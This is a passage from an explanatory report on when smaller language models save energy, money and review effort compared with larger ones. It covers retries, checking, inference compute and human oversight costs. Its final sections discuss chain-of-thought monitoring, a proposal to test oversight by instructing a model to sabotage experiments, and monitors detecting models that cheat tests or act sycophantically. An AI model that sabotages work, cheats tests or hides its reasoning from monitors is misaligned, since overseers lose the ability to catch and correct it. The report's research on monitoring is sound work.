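The crossover point also differs for energy, money and time, because two models rarely differ by the same factor on all three. Siraj and Barbati illustrate this with invented figures for six models. On a 40-step task, one model uses 8.1 watt-hours and 203 seconds per completed task, while a more reliable one uses 13.2 watt-hours and 126 seconds. Both are on the Pareto frontier, and the choice between them depends on whether the deployer cares more about energy or speed. The smallest of the six uses half as much energy per step as the first model but 21.9 watt-hours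 per completed task, so it isn't on the frontier at this length.

How much this damages the smallest-sufficient rule depends on what the deployer tests. If the company requires 95 per cent of single steps to be right, the small model in the table passes, and the rule selects it even for 100-step tasks. If the company instead requires the agent to complete 90 per cent of whole tasks at the first attempt, any model that passes needs at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, attempts per success on average. The smaller of two passing models then uses less compute per completed task whenever it uses less than 90 per cent as much per attempt as the larger one. With a threshold of 50 per cent, it would have to use less than half as much per attempt to guarantee a saving. The premise therefore largely holds for a high threshold on whole tasks, but not for a threshold on single calls, and Siraj and Barbati find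 that people usually compare models on single calls.

### Tasks that allow no second attempt

In the simplest case, limiting the number of retries lowers the average number of attempts and the chance of completing the task by the same factor, so R doesn't change. The limit can also come from the task itself. For example, an agent that sends a payment to the wrong account may not get another try.

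For a single attempt to have at least a 90 per cent chance of completing the task, ρ^L must be at least 0.9, so the task can have at most ln 0.9 / ln ρ steps. The limit is 2 steps for the 95 per cent model and 10 for the 99 per cent model. With three attempts, each needs to succeed only 54 per cent of the time, which raises the limits to 12 and 62 steps. To have a 90 per cent chance of completing a 20-step task in a single attempt, the company would need a per-step reliability of about 99.5 per cent.

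When no available model is that reliable, Siraj and Barbati advise changing the task, for example by asking a person to confirm each irreversible step. Meeting the requirement can also mean accepting a less efficient model. In their invented example, a payment is added to the 40-step task, which must then have a 95 per cent chance of completion in at most two attempts. Only the most reliable model qualifies, and it uses 19.6 watt-hours per completed task, more than twice as much as the best choice when the model can retry freely.

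### A test with 15 models

Siraj and Barbati ran a pilot with 15 open-weight models from five developers, ranging from 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. Each model did 15 runs of 150 steps on each of two tasks. In the order task, the agent kept a running total while a customer added and removed items. In the tools task, it handled requests about five orders by calling the right tool with the right details, and many requests referred back to earlier ones. A program checked every step, and the researchers measured the graphics card's power draw 20 times a second.

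The model that used the least energy per completed task changed with the length and kind of task:

| Model | Lengths at which it used the least energy: order task | Lengths at which it used the least energy: tools task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 to 2 steps | 1 to 4 steps |
| Qwen3 1.7B | None | 5 to about 20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 to about 100 | None |
| Ministral 3 3B | None | About 20 to 30 |
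| Ministral 3 8B | None | About 30 to 50 or 60 |
| Qwen3 8B | Over about 100 | None |
| Qwen3.8 27B | None | Over about 50 or 60 |

The larger models became worthwhile much sooner in the tools task because it was harder. The most reliable model, Qwen3.8 27B, made an error about once every 80 steps in the tools task, compared with once every 2,000 in the order task.

A smaller model could use much less energy per completed task than a larger one, or much more. On order tasks of 20 steps, Llama 3.2 3B used 0.39 kilojoules per completed task, about a tenth of the 4.2 used by Qwen3.8 27B. At 100 steps, Qwen3 1.7B used 39 kilojoules, almost four times the 10.4 used by Qwen3 8B.

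The 100-step comparison is less certain. Qwen3 1.7B used about 30 joules per step, or 3 kilojoules for 100 steps, so 39 kilojoules per completed task implies that only about one of its 15 runs succeeded. With its estimated reliability of 98 per cent per step, the formula gives about 23 kilojoules, roughly twice as much as Qwen3 8B instead of four times. Qwen3 1.7B was also a poor choice among the small models. Llama 3.2 3B used the same energy per step and didn't need more energy per completed task than Qwen3 8B until about 94 steps.

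In the order task, always using the largest model took a median of 300 per cent more energy than the best choice at each task length. Always using the smallest, Qwen3 0.6B, took 250 per cent more at the lengths where it completed any task, and it completed none longer than 32 steps. Qwen3 1.7B used about the same amount of energy per step as Qwen3 0.6B and was more reliable.

Siraj and Barbati observed 88 energy crossovers between pairs of models, and the formula's prediction lay inside the 95 per cent interval for 72 of them. The median difference between the predicted and observed lengths was 9 steps in the order task and 4 in the tools task. This is encouraging, but some intervals are so wide that almost any reasonable prediction would fall inside them. For Ministral 3 8B and Qwen3.8 27B in the tools task, the prediction was 55 steps and the interval ran from 23 to 88. The predictions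 also came from the same runs as the observations, so they show that the formula describes these runs but don't test whether it can predict new ones.

The tasks were synthetic, and the energy figures leave out the processor, memory and cooling. The pilot also included none of the large closed models that companies often compare with small ones. Siraj and Barbati plan a fuller study with separate test tasks and larger models. Until then, the evidence that crossovers exist is stronger than the evidence for any particular crossover length.

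### Errors that depend on earlier steps

The simplest case assumes that a model is as reliable at step 100 as at step 1. In the order task, this assumption put the estimated success rates of several mid-sized models off by 30 to 45 percentage points at some lengths. These models made their errors later than they would have at a constant error rate.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this decline in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, without letting them reason before answering.

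Every model except the two with 4 billion parameters was almost perfect on the first turn, but larger models kept the total right for many more turns. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A company that tested only single steps would have found the 8-billion and 32-billion models equally good and chosen the smaller one.

Sinha and colleagues also explain why a small gain in reliability can be valuable. Under the simple assumptions, a model with per-step reliability ρ can complete ln s / ln ρ steps with probability s. For an even chance of success, this is 34 steps at 98 per cent reliability, 69 at 99 per cent and 693 at 99.9 per cent. Scores on short tests can therefore appear to level off while the length of task a model can complete still grows quickly.

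To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with no errors in the history, most models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, though this decline was smaller in larger models and almost disappeared in those with more than 200 billion parameters. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy, even in larger models. The researchers call this self-conditioning and attribute it to language models being trained to continue a text in the most likely way, which after a series of mistakes may be another mistake. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering.

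Self-conditioning doesn't change the crossover in the simplest case, because the first error already spoils the attempt. The decline in reliability that occurs even without earlier errors does matter. If small models decline more as the task goes on, a company that measures ρ on short tasks will place the crossover too late. Energy use added to the small models' disadvantage on long tasks in Siraj and Barbati's pilot. Over 150 steps, energy per step grew up to fourfold for the smallest models, but by a quarter or less for the largest.

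Self-conditioning matters more when an agent could notice a mistake and correct it. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20 to 48 per cent involved something similar, such as an agent repeating a useless search. These are rough judgments, but they suggest the effect isn't limited to adding numbers.

A deployer can avoid these assumptions by running whole tasks of different lengths and using the measured success rate instead of ρ^L. Siraj and Barbati show that the two models' curves still cross only once if the ratio of the small model's success rate to the larger one's falls steadily with task length and the ratio of their energy use stays constant. Across 188 comparisons of energy or time in the pilot, the curves crossed once in 129, never in 11 and more than once in 48. Most of the repeated crossings involved near ties or tasks of only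 a few steps, so the choice of model usually changed once and in the expected direction.

### When trying again doesn't help

The formula for R assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Suppose instead that a model always succeeds on half of its tasks and never on the other half. With one attempt per task, it uses two attempts per success, as the formula predicts. With up to five attempts per task, it uses one on each task it can do and five on each task it can't, or six per success, so the retries use more energy without completing any more tasks.

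*Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) compares GLM-4.7-Flash, a small model, with the larger GLM-4.7 on software issues of different difficulty. The small model resolved 62 per cent of easy issues, 36 per cent of medium ones and 2 per cent of hard ones, while the large model resolved 77, 68 and 36 per cent. The small model is therefore cheaper per resolved issue only if its attempts cost less than 81 per cent of the large model's on easy issues, 53 per cent on medium ones and about 6 per cent on hard ones. Even below that cost, retrying the hard issues with the small model would probably be futile, because it may be able to solve a few of them and never the rest.

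The researchers gave the small model a time limit, then passed any unresolved issues to the large model. This cascade used fewer GPU-hours than the large model alone without reducing accuracy. Very short limits worked badly because they stopped the small model on issues it would have resolved with more time. Each model attempted each issue only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

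*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines cost-of-pass as the cost of an attempt divided by its probability of success, which is the same ratio as R for a single problem. If a model can't solve a problem, or costs more than a person would, the paper uses the estimated cost of a human expert instead. The table gives the expected cost per correct answer for three of the paper's ten models.

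| Model | Two-digit addition | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | $0.000048 | $18.58 | $15.33 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | $0.00069 | $10.43 | $8.67 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | $0.0011 | $8.18 | $2.03 |

On the competition problems, Llama-3.1-8B cost about a ninetieth as much as o3-mini per attempt but more than seven times as much per correct answer, because experts had to solve far more of the problems. On addition, where every model was accurate, the small model was 23 times cheaper. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the prices are out of date, but paying people to do the tasks a model fails can still cost far more than running the model.

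The higher-priced model can also be only slightly cheaper per task. On 16 simulated customer-service tasks, Erol and colleagues estimated that each task cost $1.29 with GPT-4o mini and $1.22 with the more expensive GPT-4o, compared with $2.06 for a person alone. When they repeated the main analysis with Indian wages, the results shifted slightly towards the cheaper models, because a model's failure costs less when the person who takes over is paid less.

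### Knowing when an attempt has succeeded

An agent can stop retrying only if a check confirms that it has succeeded. In the pilot, a program compared every step with the correct answer, but a company whose agent answers complaints has no such program.

Erol and colleagues show that the calculation can go badly wrong when answers can't be checked. They told Llama-3.1-8B to answer multiple-choice questions with a random letter. With four options, a correct answer takes four very cheap attempts on average. On the graduate-level science questions, random guessing had a cost-of-pass of about $0.0002, compared with $8.07 for the best real model. But the guesses are worthless to a user who can't tell which are right. Erol and colleagues suggest excluding such models, requiring success on several attempts in a row, or adding the cost of failures to the price.

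An imperfect check also lets through a larger share of wrong results when the model is less reliable. Suppose a check accepts every good result and 10 per cent of bad ones, and the agent retries until a result passes. On 20-step tasks, about 15 per cent of the accepted results from the 95 per cent reliable model would be wrong, compared with 2 per cent from the 99 per cent reliable model. At 60 steps, the less reliable model's share would rise to 67 per cent, because it would produce many more bad attempts for every good one.

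Good checks during a task help the small model. The formula for R assumes that every failed attempt runs through all its steps. If the agent could notice each error immediately and start again, the crossover in the example would move from 56 to about 81 steps. The benefit is greater if the agent doesn't have to go back to the beginning. Suppose the company divides a 60-step task into six parts of ten steps, checks each part and repeats only the parts that fail. The small model's energy per completed task falls from about 1,300 units to 100, and the larger model's from about 1,100 to 660. The small model is then the better choice, even though 60 steps is past the original crossover. Siraj and Barbati recommend dividing long tasks in this way, but the company must be able to check each part separately, and these figures leave out the energy used for checking.

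### More computation instead of a bigger model

A deployer can also make a small model more reliable by using more inference compute on each answer. The model can write a longer chain of thought, or it can answer several times and a program can choose one answer. A common way to choose is majority voting, which takes the most frequent answer. Another is to use a verifier, usually a second model trained to judge whether an answer is correct.

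*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) was an early and influential study of this trade-off. It tested versions of Google's PaLM 2, trained further to revise answers or judge individual steps, on 500 competition mathematics problems. Each problem's difficulty was measured by how often the model solved it in 2,048 attempts. On problems the model already solved some of the time, extra inference compute let it outperform a model about 14 times larger when both used the same total computation. On the hardest problems, extra attempts helped very little, and a larger model was the better use of computation.

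The total included training, which makes the result less useful for a deployer than it first appears. Suppose both models train on X tokens and the large one processes Y tokens in use. At six operations per parameter per token for training and two for inference, a model with a fourteenth of the parameters can spend

14 + 39·X/Y

times as much inference compute per token of the large model's output before their totals are equal. With X equal to Y, that is 53 times as much. A company choosing between two finished models saves nothing on training, so its small model breaks even at only 14 times the tokens. Its position is closest to the case in which inference greatly exceeds training. In that case, Snell and colleagues found that extra inference was still better on easy problems, but the larger model was better on hard ones. They also left out the cost of estimating how difficult each problem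 was.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that such comparisons are also limited because they mostly used models with the balance of model size and training data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. The more heavily trained small models now on sale may gain more or less from extra attempts.

More recent results on repeated answers look contradictory. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 3B, with majority voting over four answers, solved 80 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. That score was within 4 points of GPT-4o-mini's, and the cost was 43 per cent lower. But when Erol and colleagues applied majority voting with three or four votes to lightweight and large models, it didn't lower the cost of a correct answer on any of six benchmarks.

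The two studies measure different things. Four answers cost about four times as much as one, so voting lowers the cost per correct answer only if it makes the model four times as accurate. This is impossible for a model already right more than a quarter of the time. But a company that cannot check individual answers may need 80 per cent of them to be right. If voting gets a small model to 80 per cent for less than a larger model costs, it is worth paying for, even though each correct answer costs more than before.

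However, more votes do not always improve accuracy. If a model gives the correct answer 40 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 45 per cent of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. In the school mathematics test, voting over 16 answers was less accurate than voting over eight and used twice as much compute. Sinha and colleagues found that voting also helped little on their running totals. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model was much less reliable with voting than with reasoning, even when voting used as many tokens as a chain of thought. It was also less reliable with voting than a larger model was without it.

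Reasoning was much more effective for such tasks. When Sinha and colleagues gave models all of the words at once, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't add up more than a few numbers without reasoning, while its reasoning version, R1, could add over 100. Any language model is a poor choice for the addition itself, which an ordinary program can do with almost no compute. But the experiment shows that reasoning can help a model follow a plan without errors, as well as find one.

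*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes a pattern in which accuracy first rises with the length of the reasoning, then becomes unstable and falls as the model begins to repeat itself. A model can also reach the right answer, recheck it and switch to a wrong one. Shorter answers are more accurate on average, but cutting a long answer short wouldn't necessarily improve it, because a model may reason for longer when it has started badly.

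The point at which extra reasoning stops helping differs between models. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that additions to the token budget helped less as the budget grew. Of two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, R1-32B kept benefiting up to a larger budget than s1-32B did. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that extra reasoning can be harmful in state-of-the-art models too, on both text and images. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra computation works best when it produces varied attempts and there is a reliable way to judge them. Without these, a larger budget may achieve little or reduce accuracy. A deployer should therefore choose a budget the same way as a model, by testing several.

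The best method also depends on whether the deployer wants to save computation or time. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared longer reasoning with voting in a 32-billion-parameter model. Longer reasoning needed fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy, but voting could reach it 1.6 times faster because the model can write several answers at once. A customer waiting for a reply may prefer voting, while a company that runs its agents overnight would save energy with longer reasoning.

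The crossover formula can treat each reasoning budget as a separate candidate. Suppose reasoning raises the small model's per-step reliability from 95 to 98 per cent and quadruples its energy per step, while the larger model has 99 per cent reliability and uses ten times the small model's original energy per step. The small model without reasoning uses the least energy per completed task up to 44 steps, the small model with reasoning from 45 to 90, and the larger model beyond that. If reasoning raises reliability only to 96 per cent for the same fourfold increase in energy, it is never the best option, and the small model without reasoning is best up to about 56 steps and the larger model beyond that.

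## What it costs to check a model's work

The fourth premise of the argument for choosing the smallest model that is good enough is that smaller models need less oversight. If so, a company that picks one saves its reviewers' time as well as compute.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight for companies that use AI to develop AI, but the definitions fit other work too. People have oversight of a process to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it, for example by reviewing outputs for errors. Oversight capacity is their ability to do this, which depends on expertise, working hours and monitoring tools. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. The oversight gap is the difference between that demand and the oversight people carry out. They may do less than their capacity allows, because checking takes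 time and money.

A company can treat part of this capacity as an oversight budget of reviewers' hours and compute for monitoring software. At three minutes per output, checking 10,000 outputs a month takes 500 hours.

Chan and colleagues expect automation to affect both the capacity to review work and the demand for review. Models can produce more work per hour than people, so there is more to review, and people who no longer do the work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. But models also leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which would be impractical or unacceptable with human staff. More capable models could also reduce the demand for review by making fewer errors. Because the more capable model is often the larger one, this is a reason against choosing a smaller one.

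### The cost of an output

Suppose the company with the support emails lets a model decide refund requests. Let c be the cost of inference for one decision and e the probability that the decision is wrong. Staff review a share r of the decisions at a cost of v each, and a review catches a share d of the errors. Repairing an error costs f, and missing one costs m. The expected cost per decision is

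c + r·v + r·e·d·f + e·(1 − r·d)·m

The four terms are the costs of inference, review, repairs and missed errors. In an invented example, the small model costs $0.002 per decision and is wrong 8 per cent of the time, while the large model costs $0.02 and is wrong 3 per cent of the time. A review takes three minutes at $40 an hour, so it costs $2, and it catches 80 per cent of errors. A repair costs $5 and a missed error costs $50.

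| Cost per decision | Small model, no review | Small model, full review | Large model, no review | Large model, full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | $0.002 | $0.002 | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Review | 0 | $2.00 | 0 | $2.00 |
| Repairs | 0 | $0.32 | 0 | $0.12 |
| Missed errors | $4.00 | $0.80 | $1.50 | $0.30 |
| Total | $4.00 | $3.12 | $1.52 | $2.44 |

Review pays for the small model but not for the large one. In general, it pays when

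e·d·(m − f) > v

With these costs, that means an error rate above about 5.6 per cent. If the company uses the cheapest option for each model, the large model costs less than half as much per decision as the small one and needs no reviewers, while the small one needs 500 hours of review a month for 10,000 decisions. Inference with the large model costs an extra 1.8 cents per decision, so one review costs as much as switching 111 decisions to the large model.

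The large model is still cheaper if these numbers change moderately. If a missed error costs $100 instead of $50, reviewing the large model's decisions also saves money. With full review, its total cost is then $2.74, compared with $3.92 for the small model.

Without review, the small model is cheaper overall only if a missed error costs less than the break-even cost for two models on the Pareto frontier (here $0.018 / 0.05 = $0.36), or if the small model is nearly as accurate as the large one on the job. When a missed error costs $50, the small model's error rate has to be within 0.04 percentage points of the large model's.

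If the company has to review every decision, the gap between the models shrinks to 68 cents. The small model could then be the cheaper choice if reviewers checked each of its decisions in under two minutes instead of three, or if each missed error cost about $7 instead of $50. The company might reduce the damage from errors by limiting what the model may do, but it could usually put the same limits on the large model.

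Reviewers may also find a large model's errors harder to catch. If they still catch 80 per cent of the small model's errors and a share d of the large model's, the large model costs $3.52 − $1.35·d per decision. That cost is more than $3.12 only if d is below about 29 per cent.

In this formula, a model's size affects the total cost only through the price of inference, unless it also changes the error rate, the review time, the share of errors caught or the damage errors do. Being smaller therefore doesn't by itself reduce the oversight a model needs, and a higher error rate increases it if everything else is equal.

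### Where to spend limited review

The formula is linear in r, so if all decisions look alike, the company should review either all of them or none. It can do better if it knows which ones are more likely to be wrong.

Suppose that, as in the earlier email example, the small model gets 6 per cent of English decisions and 26 per cent of Polish ones wrong, and a tenth of the requests are in Polish. The average error rate is again 8 per cent. Each review costs $2 and reduces error costs by an average of $2.16 for an English decision and $9.36 for a Polish one. Reviewing only the Polish decisions lowers the average total cost per decision from $4.00 to about $3.27. This achieves 84 per cent of the net saving from full review, with a tenth as many reviews.

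Carlos Azevedo, an independent researcher, proposes a more general method of allocation. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, considers a workflow in which AI agents do tasks and a corrector, which can be a person or another model, reviews some of the results. Let σ(x) be the agent's success rate on tasks of type x before correction, and α(x) the share of those tasks that the agent may handle under supervision. Leaving out time, the problem is to

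minimise ∫ α(x)²·√g(x) dx
subject to ∫ α(x)·σ(x) dx ≥ p_min·|S|

where |S| is the size of the range of tasks and p_min is the required quality. The weight g = 1/(σ(1 − σ)) is the Fisher information, a statistical measure of how sharply results distinguish one success rate from another close to it. Squaring α makes each further unit of supervised work on a task type more expensive than the last, so that the solution spreads the work out instead of concentrating it on the few best types. The solution is

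α*(x) = min(α_max(x), (λ/2)·σ·√(σ(1 − σ)))

where α_max(x) is a cap based on the agent's record and λ is just large enough to meet the quality target.

Below the cap, α* is largest when the agent succeeds 75 per cent of the time. At a success rate of 50 per cent it is about three quarters of that maximum, and at 99 per cent it is about a third. Azevedo explains that review rarely finds errors when the agent is very good, and has diminishing returns when most of the agent's work needs redoing.

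But α is the amount of work given to the agent, not the amount of review. Taken literally, the solution assigns an agent less of the work it does almost perfectly than of the work it gets wrong a quarter of the time. This happens because the weight √g grows very large as σ approaches 1, which makes nearly perfect work seem to take a lot of effort to supervise. The simple cost formula is more sensible. In it, the value of a review rises steadily with the error rate, until the work is so poor that a person should do it from the start.

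A second result in the paper is more useful for choosing a model. If review catches a share d of errors, the accuracy after review is 1 − e(1 − r·d). To reach a threshold τ, the company must review at least a share

r ≥ (τ − (1 − e)) / (e·d)

of the outputs. In Azevedo's example, an agent is right 55 per cent of the time, the corrector catches 65 per cent of errors and the target is 80 per cent, so the corrector has to review at least 85 per cent of the outputs.

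Review can therefore make an inadequate model good enough, but not for every value of τ. If τ is 95 per cent, the small model in the refund example qualifies once staff review 47 per cent of its decisions, which costs 94 cents per decision in reviewers' time. The large model qualifies without review for an extra 1.8 cents. If τ is 99 per cent, the large model needs review of 83 per cent of its decisions, and the small model can't qualify, because even full review brings it only to 98.4 per cent. When full review isn't enough, Azevedo recommends using a more capable agent, improving correction or dividing the task into easier parts.

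Review can also hide how good the model is, a problem Azevedo calls masking. A manager who sees only the small model's 98.4 per cent accuracy after review might conclude that it no longer needs reviewers. Without them, the share of wrong decisions that reach customers would rise from 1.6 to 8 per cent. In one simulation, a policy based on corrected results gave agents 36 per cent too much authority. Azevedo advises companies to record results before and after correction and to base the model's authority on the uncorrected results.

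Masking can build up along a workflow, because each step receives work that someone has already corrected. Azevedo illustrates this with a reconstructed software project of 2,400 items that pass through a code generator, a reviewing agent, three parallel checks and a final decision to accept the change. The reviewing agent was right 62 per cent of the time before correction and 90 per cent after it, the widest gap in the workflow. Azevedo concludes that the project should improve this step before spending more on the final decision, since its errors affect every later step.

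The evidence for the method comes mainly from simulations built on the same assumptions as the theory. Directing review to the right corrector and the most uncertain items raised quality only from 0.545 to 0.579. Azevedo didn't compare the method with strong alternatives. The theory treats every output as either right or wrong and assumes that different agents' errors are independent. It also assumes that a corrector catches the same share of errors no matter how much work arrives, which is doubtful for human reviewers.

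### When output outgrows review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses unusually detailed data from a software company to examine what happens to review when AI increases output. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before it becomes part of the product. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal to double, within twelve months, the number of pull requests completed per engineer.

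The company reached its goal after ten months. By then, it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from 39 to 21 per cent. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. These figures are what one would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention to spread over more work. They don't prove that reviewers caught fewer errors, because a reviewer may read a good change carefully and approve it without comment.

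He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers weren't more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These coarse measures miss faults nobody has noticed yet and code that will be harder to maintain. The company may have been reviewing more than it needed to, or automated review may have made up for the loss. The costs may also not have appeared yet.

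The study covers one company that gave its developers unlimited AI budgets, so He and colleagues regard the gain in output as an upper bound, not an industry average. They also didn't compare models of different sizes. Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and a smaller model would have cost less to run. But if it made more errors, it would have added work for reviewers who were already overloaded.

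Suppose a heavier load makes the refund reviewers spend half as long on each decision and catch half as many errors. A review then costs $1 and catches 40 per cent of errors. Reviewing all of the small model's decisions still saves money, but the total cost rises from $3.12 to $3.56, and the share of all decisions that are wrong and get through triples from 1.6 to 4.8 per cent. Giving a fixed team more work can therefore raise the total cost even though each review costs less.

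### Automated reviewers

Monitoring software can reduce the work of human reviewers because its checking cost, v, is so low. Suppose an automated check costs 2 cents and catches half of the errors. Running it on every decision the large model makes lowers the total cost per decision from $1.52 to about $0.87. If the check also flags 10 per cent of correct decisions, and a person reviews every flag at a cost of $2 each, the total is about $1.09, still well below $1.52.

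A second automated check may add less than the first. If two checks each catch half of the errors, together they catch 75 per cent when they are independent, but only 50 per cent when they catch the same errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for two human reviewers and 5.1 per cent for a human and an AI. The AI reviewers were still useful, as most of the criticisms that only they raised were correct.

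A trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, had a similar result. In a survey reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 53.9 per cent of respondents found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4 per cent thought the reviews had missed points that a human would probably have caught. Criticising a research paper differs from checking a refund, where there is usually a right answer. Still, both studies suggest that a company with one automated check should consider adding some human review before it buys a second check of the same kind.

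### Legal duties of human oversight

Some deployers can't choose freely how much to review. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

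The European Commission's *Article 26* page states that deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. A company therefore can't meet its obligations with monitoring software alone, however cheap and accurate.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone high-risk systems is now 2 December 2027.

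Under Article 14, oversight must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The article doesn't mention model size. A company that switches from a large model to a small one to screen job applicants has the same duty as before, and it may need more checks if the small model makes more mistakes.

The article also doesn't generally require a person to check every output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before a deployer acts on it. The law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. With the costs from the refund example, two independent reviewers would bring the small model's total to $4.55 and the large model's to $4.22. The large model would still be cheaper, but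 the gap would fall to about 32 cents because the reviewers would catch nearly all of either model's errors.

Having a person approve a model's outputs doesn't make the oversight effective. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn that a human in the loop can merely make an automated process look supervised if the system isn't designed to let that person exercise judgment. They distinguish control, which aims to prevent failures before or during operation, from oversight, which mainly detects and corrects them afterwards. They argue that an overseer who doesn't understand the system can't reliably detect its failures. A reviewer who approves hundreds of decisions a day may follow the required procedure but catch few errors.

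Regulators will find it hard to tell whether human oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish this, partly because it depends on whether the overseers remain aware of their own bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't deal adequately with the design and context that cause people to rely on a system too much. For example, training a reviewer to recognise automation bias will achieve little if the employer allows ten seconds per decision.

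A company can test its reviewers by planting known errors among the outputs and counting how many they find. Chan and colleagues propose a similar test for AI laboratories. Researchers would instruct a model to sabotage experiments and record how often the oversight system catches it. If the refund reviewers find 80 of 100 planted errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 71 to 87 per cent, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as the model's own. The company should run the test during a normal working day, because reviewers who have extra time or know about the test may catch more errors than usual.

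## Whether smaller models are easier to monitor

A small model that makes more errors could still need less oversight if monitors caught a larger share of them (a higher d in the cost formula for review). The safety argument for choosing small models relies on roughly this assumption. Nobody can follow what even a small language model is doing by reading its parameters, so the claim is mostly about its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts.

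A model produces each token by computing intermediate numbers, called activations, that people can't read directly. People can read the token, which also feeds into the model's next steps. The model can do the computation for a hard problem within its activations or spread it over many written tokens, called its chain of thought. A larger model does more computation per token, so it can get further before it has to write anything down. For this reason, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) suggests that larger models might be harder to monitor than smaller ones of equal ability. But it also says that small models may be worse at using their chain of thought, which could make them harder to monitor.

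In this argument, the relevant measure of size is computation per token. If the argument is right, monitoring a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, only 3 billion of them active, should be more like monitoring a small model than a dense 35-billion-parameter one.

### How OpenAI measured monitorability

Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another language model, can predict properties of a model's behaviour from what the monitor can observe. The property may be misconduct, such as cheating on a test, or something harmless, such as using a hint. Monitorability depends on both the monitor and the model, because a better monitor can infer more from the same text.

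OpenAI's research paper on the subject, *Monitoring Monitorability*, introduced 13 evaluations with 24 environments in December 2025. They are of three types:

| Type | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change the task in a controlled way, for example by adding a hint | Whether the change influenced the model's answer |
| Process | Choose problems with few valid solutions, which experts list in advance | Which steps the model took |
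| Outcome property | Measure a property of the output independently, such as whether a program cheats its tests | Whether the output has that property |

The main metric is g-mean², which Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, define as

g-mean² = (true positive rate) × (true negative rate)

The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of other cases that it does not flag. The score is the product of the two rates. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and so does one that flags nothing, even if misconduct is so rare that flagging nothing is right 99 per cent of the time. Flagging at random with probability q scores q(1 − q), which is at most 0.25.

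Two monitors with the same g-mean² can create very different amounts of work for staff. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs involve misconduct. A monitor with a true positive rate of 80 per cent and a true negative rate of 90 per cent scores 0.72, and so does one with the two rates swapped. The first catches 80 cases and raises 990 false alarms, while the second catches 90 cases and raises 1,980. If staff have to look at every flag, catching the ten extra cases means reviewing 990 more false alarms. A higher score for small models therefore wouldn't prove that they need less of the oversight budget.

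OpenAI found that monitors did much better in almost every setting when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and final outputs. Models also tended to be easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. But monitorability was very low in one test of sycophancy, where a model changes its behaviour to please the user.

### The monitorability tax

To study how size affects monitorability, OpenAI trained a family of models with pretraining compute that varied about 100-fold. It then trained every model on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The researchers ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and recorded its monitorability and its average score on three standard tests of ability.

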